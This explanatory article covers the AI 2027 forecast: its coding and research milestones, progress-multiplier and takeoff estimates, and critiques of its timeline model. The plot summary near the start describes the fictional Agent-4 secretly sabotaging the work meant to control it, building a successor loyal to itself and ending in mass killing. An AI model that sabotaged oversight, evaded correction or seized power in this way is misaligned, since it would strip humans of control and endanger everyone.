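# AI 2027 and the superhuman coder as the start of an intelligence explosion

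## What AI 2027 forecasts and the milestones it uses

AI 2027 is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts AI, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By the end of 2027, it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. In the story, AI that does AI research drives this progress. Programs that code as well as the best human engineers help build better programs faster, and those programs speed up the work further. This loop is often called an intelligence explosion.

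Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by the research organisation RAND. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the motive was that plenty of people said AI might take over, but he thought hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like.

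The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its AI models, Agent-1 through Agent-4. In early 2026 Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would be without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it a month later. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and there are signs that it is quietly sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control. An employee leaks the evidence, and in October a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

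AI 2027 has two endings, which share everything up to October 2027, including the automation of coding and then of research. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and a rather small group of humans stays in charge. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and they warn that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation either.

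Several research supplements came out with the story, and two of them make the argument about coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with the forecasting firm FutureSearch, estimates when AI will automate coding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The story was only partly based on these forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that both came fairly late in the project and mostly explained the team's reasoning, since moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast did help set the spacing between milestones.

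### How AI research works

Companies can improve AI by using more computing power ("compute") or by finding better software, meaning algorithms and data that get more ability out of the same compute. The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 comes mainly from better software, because a better algorithm can be used in the next model almost at once, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity.

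Researchers find better software by experiment. Suppose a researcher suspects that a change to the training method would help a model learn more from the same data. Someone has to write the code, train a small model with it, check that nothing broke, and compare the result with a model trained the old way. Then the researcher has to decide what the result means and what to try next. Most ideas fail, and some that work on a small model don't work on a large one.

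In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, most of the company's compute goes into one big training run. The teams share the rest, each doing perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test and debug code. Ideas that do well get larger tests, and the best end up in the big run. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiment. Compute is therefore almost always scarce, and a team that finishes its code sooner does not automatically get more of it.

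They divide this work into two kinds of activity, and most of the later argument turns on the division:

- **Experiment implementation** is coding up experiments, running them and monitoring them.
- **Experiment selection** is thinking of experiments, deciding which deserve the compute, and working out what the results imply.

"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Two teams with equally good programmers and equal compute can progress at very different speeds if one keeps choosing more informative experiments.

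Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first. There is a lot of code to learn from, and a computer can often check whether new code works by running tests on it. Judging whether an experiment was worth running is much harder and may take months. Automating implementation alone would make writing code almost instant, but training runs would take as long as before, and the people choosing them would be no better at choosing them. AI 2027 depends on this still making research as a whole several times faster.

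### The four milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). To reach it, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The agents must also have varied enough expertise to be 30 times faster than its top coders in other specialities.

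"Faster" here refers to the time a task takes, not to how quickly the AI produces text, and it leaves out time spent waiting for experiments to run. Coding tasks include implementing an experiment but not coming up with it or deciding its priority. In the story, OpenBrain reaches this level with 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together amount to 50,000 of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. (One agent can use several copies of the model at once, hence the two figures.)

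Three further milestones follow. The dates are those of the race ending.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, including experiment selection, with the same speed and numbers | August 2027 |
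| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research at a level far above the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 introduces Agent-4 as the superhuman researcher in its September chapter, so the dates are slightly inexact even within the story.

"Far above" has a numerical meaning. If *m* is the value of the labour of the company's median researcher and *t* is the value of its top researcher's, the top researcher is better by a factor of *t/m*. A SIAR has to be better than the top researcher by the square of that factor, so its labour is worth *t* × (*t/m*)². If the top researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's, a SIAR's would be worth nine times the top researcher's, before counting its speed and the number of copies. The test for ASI is similar,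 but it covers every cognitive task and compares the AI with whole professions instead of one company's staff.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original forecasts in December 2025, changed the main coding milestone to the automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. With an AC and no human coders, the work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Like the SC, the AC gets 5% of the compute, but it only has to match the existing staff. An SC has to match a staff with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the best coder and working 30 times faster. Any SC would therefore count as an AC, but an AC could fall far short of an SC, so forecast dates for the two are not interchangeable. The new model also dropped the 30-times requirements from the definition of an SAR.

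### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland connect the milestones to dates using a quantity they call the AI R&D progress multiplier. It measures how much faster a leading company improves its algorithms with the help of its AI systems than it would without them, assuming it adds little compute in either case. If the company achieves in one week with that help what would otherwise take five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

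The AI R&D progress multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for training runs to finish. It therefore differs from a measure of programmer productivity, since AI could make programmers five times more productive while algorithms improved only slightly faster. The multiplier also covers only software. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, so making algorithmic progress four times faster only roughly doubles the overall pace.

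The multiplier compares research with AI to what humans would have managed alone, and humans would also have found the work getting harder. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a multiplier of 100 when human researchers alone would have run out of improvements in five to ten years. The AI would reach the same limits in about 18 to 37 days, rather than making discoveries at 100 times the old rate indefinitely.

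For the superhuman coder, the story uses a multiplier of "only" 4. The takeoff forecast uses 5, a best guess based on estimates of how much each part of the research process would gain from fast coding. Both numbers are far below 30 because the authors had already allowed for a good deal of waiting and for human bottlenecks. To refute them, a critic has to show that these bottlenecks are worse than the authors assumed, not just that they exist.

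### The central claim

AI 2027 claims that AI which excels at coding is enough to start the loop, even if its research taste is no better than an ordinary researcher's. At first, human scientists supply the missing judgement. Faster research then produces AI with better taste, which can take over the rest of the research, and the process ends with AI that is superhuman at everything.

In one supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the first SC's research taste at about the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. They add that even without human help its labour would probably be worth more than the median researcher's, because its engineering would make up for its weaker judgement. In another supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic guess that its taste would be at least at the 50th percentile among researchers at leading AI companies. Neither estimate depends on the first SC being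 a brilliant scientist, and the definition of an SC requires no particular level of taste.

In AI 2027, AI takes over research from humans in stages. In March 2027 OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because research taste has proved hard to train. But with coding automated, the company can quickly build training environments that teach Agent-3 the skills it lacks, such as working with a thousand other copies on open research problems. By June most of the staff have nothing useful to add, but removing all the humans would still halve the pace of research. Agent-4 is the first AI to surpass the best humans at the whole job of AI research.

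In AI 2027, the superhuman coder has broad abilities, though AI surpasses the best humans in every field only later. Agent-1 already knows more facts than any human and is a good hacker, and in July OpenBrain sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 that does many kinds of office work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of an AI's research skill to transfer to other fields, so they count the spread from AI research to all other cognitive tasks as only about half as big a jump as the one from SAR to SIAR. They still consider the full step from SIAR to ASI the largest of the three. Their median estimate is that human researchers would need 95 years to complete it without AI help or more training compute, which the AI's own research speed would cut to about two months.

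AI 2027 makes two forecasts, one about when the superhuman coder will arrive and one about the takeoff that follows. The takeoff forecast assumes that the coder arrives in March 2027, but it could arrive years later and still set off an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a later arrival would also lengthen their takeoff forecast, because slow progress up to that point would suggest that the later milestones are also hard to reach.

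### The most likely year and the median

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode) for all this to happen, but their median dates, by which they gave it a 50% chance of having happened, were later. The title led many readers to think they expected it in 2027, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website to clarify their position.

The two can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. An event cannot happen before today, but it can be delayed by decades, and those late possibilities drag the median back without making any one late year very likely. Lifland is a good example. His overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. Kokotajlo was the closest to the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his own blog,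 Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had been 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. The team left the dates alone, partly because 2027 was still his most likely year and partly because changing them would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that the team could not safely rule out. (The team's forecasts have moved again since.)

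AI 2027 also treats the speed of progress after the superhuman coder as uncertain. In its race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of about a year, which puts superintelligence in April 2028 if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

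## The authors' case for starting from coding

The forecast of about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence comes from two estimates that Kokotajlo and Lifland make for each step between milestones: how long human researchers would need without AI help, and how much AI would speed up the work.

### Why coding comes first

Coding comes first partly by definition. Writing code is part of AI research, so an AI that can do all of the research can also do the coding, and the superhuman coder (SC) cannot arrive after the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The two could still arrive together, so AI 2027 needs other reasons to expect a gap between them.

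The authors' main reasons are that code is plentiful and easier to check than research judgement. Easy checking also makes it cheap for companies to generate more training problems. The AI systems of early 2025 already helped researchers more with code than with choosing experiments. Erdil and Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI suspect that AI might take over general labour before AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have a reason to automate AI research early. They don't elaborate, but their forecast suggests the reason is that a company that speeds up its own research gets better AI, which speeds up the research again.

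They acknowledge that checking code has limits. A test can catch a crash, but it is much harder to test whether code is secure and does what the scientist in charge intended. A superhuman coder has to manage that kind of work too. If companies find a way to train for it, the same methods might also teach research judgement, which would shrink the gap between coder and researcher.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect the first SC to be able to do much more than the coding that the milestone requires. The takeoff forecast puts its research taste at the 25th percentile of researchers at a leading AI company, and Lifland and Jurkovic put it at the 50th or higher. These researchers are a highly selected group. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher there has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, so an AI a little below the company's median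 could still be a better scientist than most people in the field. They also expect AI to match the company's median researcher in overall value up to three months before the SC arrives.

### From 100 times faster coding to 5 times faster progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the combined effect of an SC's speed, numbers and skill at a coding speedup of "about 100x".

Since training runs would be no faster, a team that spent half its time coding and half waiting would only double its pace. The authors get from there to 5 because they expect the company to reorganise its research around cheap code and so learn more from the same compute. Their estimate has five parts:

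| Factor | What changes | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | The company can concentrate its compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Teams look for versions of their projects that need less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | Agents catch bugs before a run, monitor it, and stop it once the result is clear | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | One experiment can test more variables or rule out more alternative explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 |
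| Lack of diversity | Copies of the same AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The first factor is the largest. Suppose the company's best team normally gets 20% of the compute. Giving it everything would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because it would have few important experiments to run while it wrote the next one. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one finishes, so the team could use all the compute and go about five times faster. The other teams would have to wait, so the authors estimate a smaller speedup of 1.5 to 3 times for research as a whole.

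Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives about 5.8. The authors' simulation gives a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18 with every factor at the top.

They then round down to 5. The breakdown leaves out the SC's help with choosing experiments and building training environments, which would raise the figure. But they may have missed some bottlenecks, and the same method gives an implausibly high answer for the SAR. They stress that 5 is a guess. In the timelines supplement, Jurkovic's median guess was 5.5, and Lifland's was 8.5 with an 80% range from 2.5 to 40.

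### From coder to researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities for how far a superhuman coder (SC) is from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). For each, they ask how long humans would need to develop the SAR with a fixed number of researchers, no help from the SC and no extra compute.

| What the step requires | Probability | Human-only time (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
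| New training environments that need no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% reflects how bad people are at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Things people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for machines, and the reverse, which is known as Moravec's paradox. A great scientist may differ from a great engineer mostly in knowledge, while both rely on the same ability to plan and to notice when they are stuck. If so, an AI that had learned engineering would already have most of what it needed to do science.

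In the middle two cases, the SC lacks skills it was never trained in. Engineers would have to build exercises such as managing a team of SCs, replicating a paper, or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. In another exercise, an AI whose training data ended six months ago could try to predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. The longer estimate applies if such exercises need so much computing power that better algorithms must be found first.

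In the last case, further engineering of the existing design would not be enough. For example, an AI that does research may need to learn from far fewer examples than one that codes, and that ability might depend on the basic learning algorithm. The authors expect solving such a problem to take years but not decades. They cite as precedent the roughly ten years of progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo, which beat top human players at Go, to EfficientZero, which learns games from much less experience.

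Together the cases give a 15% chance of no gap and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. Lifland told AXRP that these human-only times are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to even ask someone about them. Some of the estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland extrapolated to the later milestones.

### Turning years into months

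Four years of human work would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5. But the AI improves during that time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next.

Call the human-only time *H*, the starting multiplier *a* and the final multiplier *b*. After *s* years' worth of the work, the multiplier is *a* × (*b/a*)^(*s/H*). Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. Adding up the pieces gives:

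time = (*H/a*) × (1 − *a/b*) / ln(*b/a*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the authors' medians, the three steps come out as follows:

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.4 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The authors' published median for the first step is 0.3 years. It would be higher if their simulation didn't include the 15% chance that there is no gap at all. The median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, which is longer than the three medians added together. This is because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and one slow step is enough to delay the total.

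The formula also shows which guesses matter most. Doubling the human-only time doubles the answer. Cutting the SC's multiplier from 5 to 2, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the first step from 0.4 to about 0.7 years, which delays the forecast by only a few months. The multiplier for full research automation matters more because it affects every later step. If an SAR multiplied progress by only 10 and a SIAR by 100, the second step would take about nine months instead of less than four.

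Professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave somewhat longer estimates. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first step. Three gave one year for the second, assuming an SAR in 2027. The authors' own ranges are too narrow because, for lack of time, they treated the multipliers as fixed numbers in the simulation.

### Where 25, 250 and 2,000 come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier the way they had estimated the superhuman coder's, by listing the ways it would help and multiplying their effects. This gave 417, which they discarded because it felt too high. They settled on 25 after two other methods gave 26 and 24.

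For the first of these, the authors started by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times faster while the total compute stays the same, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. They had asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of the current pace. Since researchers at leading companies depend more on compute, the authors lowered this to 40% and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Working 30 times faster at 22% of the pace gives a speedup of about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or a speedup of nearly 8, but the difference is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.) They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then cut the result roughly in half because the copies would think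 alike.

The 2.5 comes from another small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company matched its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Because a real company already has some excellent people, the authors assumed that replacing its actual staff would give half of this gain in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

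The other method uses a March 2024 survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, all working 30 times faster. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then applied the same factor of 2.5 for quality.

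They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. However, both methods use the 2.5 from the same eight people, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The five employees' answers also give a reason to doubt the estimate of 5 for the SC. When they rated each source of speedup separately, their numbers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. The SC's 5.8 also comes from multiplying separate sources, and there is no direct survey answer to compare it with.

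For the later milestones, the authors assume that greater ability keeps speeding up progress beyond the human range. The eight friends attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. An SIAR is two such jumps above an SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the progress multiplier from 25 to 250. The authors count the last step as about 1.25 of these tenfold jumps, which would multiply progress by about 18, but they reduce this to 8 for diminishing returns and arrive at 2,000. They see no sign that the best human researchers are close to a ceiling, since the top of the human range looks spread out rather than bunched up. That is a reason to expect some room for improvement above the human range, but eight people's impressions of their colleagues can't show how much.

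### Diminishing returns

The estimate of 19 human-only years between SAR and SIAR depends on how quickly research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that every doubling of the total research effort so far makes the AI's labour more valuable by the same factor. They estimate that matching the company's median researcher takes 10 human-only years and that reaching the SAR takes 5 more, so total effort grows by a factor of 1.5. The jump from SAR to SIAR is twice as big, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice over, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If getting from the median researcher to the SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60.

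Economists' models of this process often use a number called *r*, the number of times the AI's labour doubles in value for each doubling of total research effort. Each doubling in value takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the AI doing that work is now twice as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1, even without more compute, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

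Kokotajlo and Lifland put *r* at about 4, which means each doubling would take 59% as long as the previous one. Tom Davidson, who had built an earlier model of AI takeoff, was by then using about 1.2, down from 2 in 2022. At 1.2 each doubling takes 89% as long, so Davidson also expected acceleration, but it would be much gentler and a small drop in *r* would end it.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had historically improved with how fast research effort had grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that software had probably improved faster, which in their model implies an *r* above 1.

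Kokotajlo and Lifland object that such data mostly measure efficiency, such as how much less compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. They want to know how much more compute the 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025, and they think no amount might be enough. They compare the older algorithm to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, but they think doubling is not enough.

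They may be right about what the data miss, but they have no measurement to replace it. Their estimate of 4 for *r* comes from the guesses above. Going from 10 years of effort to 15 is about 0.6 of a doubling, and their survey suggests that the AI's contribution would grow about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, in that time. If that growth took 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be 2.3. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden likewise note that the AI 2027 forecast relies less on estimated returns to research and more on guesses about human-only time, and they place it towards the aggressive end. According to AI Futures Project, the team later found that its simulation had in effect used values lower than the stated 4, with 2.77 and 1.56 at different points.

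### The December 2025 revision

The model that replaced this calculation in December 2025 treats coding and research taste separately and includes the compute available for experiments, which can grow over time. Faster coding helps less and less as the supply of compute limits experiments. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that even unlimited coding labour, with taste and experiment compute held fixed, would speed up software progress only about 15 times. Improvements in taste don't reach a limit so early, because better taste makes every experiment more valuable. Lifland expects taste to drive most of any very fast takeoff.

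Better software improves the AI's taste, which makes research more productive, but each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. Better taste alone accelerates progress only if its effect on productivity outweighs this growing difficulty.

With Lifland's median estimates, each doubling of the AI's speedup would take 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 in the older formula, even lower than Davidson's. The uncertainty is large, though. In 38% of simulations each doubling still takes less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings accelerate at least as sharply as in the original forecast. Growing compute and better coding also help, so takeoff could be quick without acceleration from taste. In a separate result that happens to be the same number, the model gives a 38% chance that the step from SC to ASI is as fast as the original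 median of about a year.

Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The team had little direct evidence about this, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields. Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff forecast to be faster because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He gave a 30% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three. In the interview he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten.

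In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, began to account for the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm has any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Another change in the same update had the opposite effect: Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, citing early results from a test by P-Zero Research.

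Three months later the team concluded that its model had underestimated the pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used an estimate of Anthropic's progress from METR, an AI evaluation group, to infer that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times faster than its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They all now expect an SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, although they have not worked out which of the model's assumptions was wrong.

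## The dispute over when coding will be automated

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. Both methods start from tests by METR and assume that AI will increasingly speed up the research that improves it. The dispute is mostly about how they extended the trends beyond the data.

### Extending the time horizon

METR gives software tasks to skilled people and AI systems, and records how long the people take. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. An AI with a one-hour horizon at 80% success completes 80% of the tasks that take people an hour, though it may work much faster than they do.

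The forecast starts from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in early 2025. METR had found that horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but about every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic used a doubling time of 4.5 months.

They then had to decide how long a horizon an SC would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. Lifland thought an SC would have to handle projects that take the best engineers about six months. He guessed that this was equivalent to 10 years of work, or 20,000 hours, on METR's scale, because METR's tasks and human testers differ from real projects and top engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

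Lifland and Jurkovic were also unsure whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would slow down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released. After they allowed for AI's help with research, both median forecasts were in 2027.

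### Adding up the gaps

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark "saturated" at a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human would average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

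An AI that saturated RE-Bench would still fall short of an SC, because the problems are fairly small and come with automatic scoring. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to close each one:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
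| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Including AI's help and the wait for saturation, the method gave median dates of 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively. Lifland trusted this method more than the simple extrapolation because it accounted directly for the differences between benchmark problems and real work.

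### The accelerating curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the forecast and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique mainly disputed the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

From 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 250 hours is 10 doublings, and Lifland's target, 80 times longer, takes about six more. Before any help from AI, the two curves reach these targets after very different waits:

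| Target horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's harder target adds 28 months on the first curve and less than 8 on the second. However many doublings are needed, the second curve completes them within 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the target makes little difference on that curve. The starting point also makes little difference. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the SC was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

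In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed that the nanosecond result showed a fault in the model. But he argued that the forecasters had chosen their probabilities for the AI of 2025, and that they could fix the model by starting the acceleration only once time horizons reached minutes.

Lifland had already made a similar change in an update dated 7 May 2025, which appeared on the website in June. In the updated forecast, the acceleration starts immediately in only 25% of simulations and becomes more likely as horizons grow. Its rate is also uncertain instead of fixed at 10%. But titotal found the delayed start just as arbitrary. Lifland replied that the case for acceleration is stronger for long tasks because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

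The original forecast gave two main arguments for acceleration. The first was that horizons had grown faster since 2024, but METR had pointed out that this could be a one-time gain from training AI to work as an agent. The second was that for people, the step from one-month to two-month projects seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day projects. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The accelerating curve also implies that horizons would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. It is hard to see what would improve the AI so quickly, especially since the model counts AI's help with research separately.

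Mowshowitz found the second argument convincing. He argued that someone who can keep a project going for a year has solved most of the problems of keeping it going for ten, and that an AI that recovers from its mistakes need not fail just because a task is long. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration should start or how strong it should be.

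METR's data could not settle this either, because it had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to it that looked almost the same up to 2025, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Mowshowitz took this as a reason for more uncertainty in both directions. Lifland said that even without any built-in acceleration, his updated model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

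The acceleration matters less in the gaps method, where horizons don't have to grow as much. But titotal thought that method was in many ways worse, because it relied on uncheckable guesses about future AI. For example, it assumed that horizons would be doubling about every three months by the time AI saturated RE-Bench, even in simulations where the doubling time was supposed to stay constant. Lifland conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon results.

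### Problems in the code

The simulation used dates for RE-Bench saturation that the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up gave the ranges, but still thought the presentation misleading. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have been clearer.

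A graph on the AI 2027 website also had errors. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and the curve did not come from the model. Members of the team had publicly compared new AI systems with the graph. Lifland, prompted by titotal, plotted simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that the graph did not represent them.

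The most important problem was in the formula for how much AI helps with research. When titotal applied it to past years, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Mowshowitz accepted the calculation but wasn't sure it mattered, since AI might help little until it passed some threshold and then help a lot.

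In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this formula. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast as humans working alone, its extra contribution is 0.1. They had meant this extra contribution to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole 1.1. With a final multiplier of 8.5, research halfway to an SC should have been 1.87 times as fast as humans alone, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug brought the median forward by about nine months. It also explains titotal's odd result, because the faulty formula, run backwards, falls towards zero instead of levelling off at the human pace.

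Lifland's May 2025 update had already corrected another error in the same part of the model, which had not properly allowed for software improvements getting harder to find. This correction was the largest change in the update and moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon method and 8 months later in the gaps method. In total, the update moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps method.

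### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal also objected to how people used the forecast. The elaborate modelling made a short story look like rigorous research, and some readers were basing life decisions on it. In physics, a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. The critique recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and offered no alternative forecast.

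Lifland defended the model as the "least bad" one available. He argued that publishing it showed where the team's dates came from and let other people find mistakes and build something better. The team paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland agreed that having so many parameters set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast, but he didn't think anyone could predict advanced AI by extending trends alone.

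Mowshowitz added that a model has to be good enough to use, not just the least bad, and he thought this one was. People have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists, and he thought an explicit estimate served them better than an unstated guess. He still considered 2027 plausible, although his own median was substantially later.

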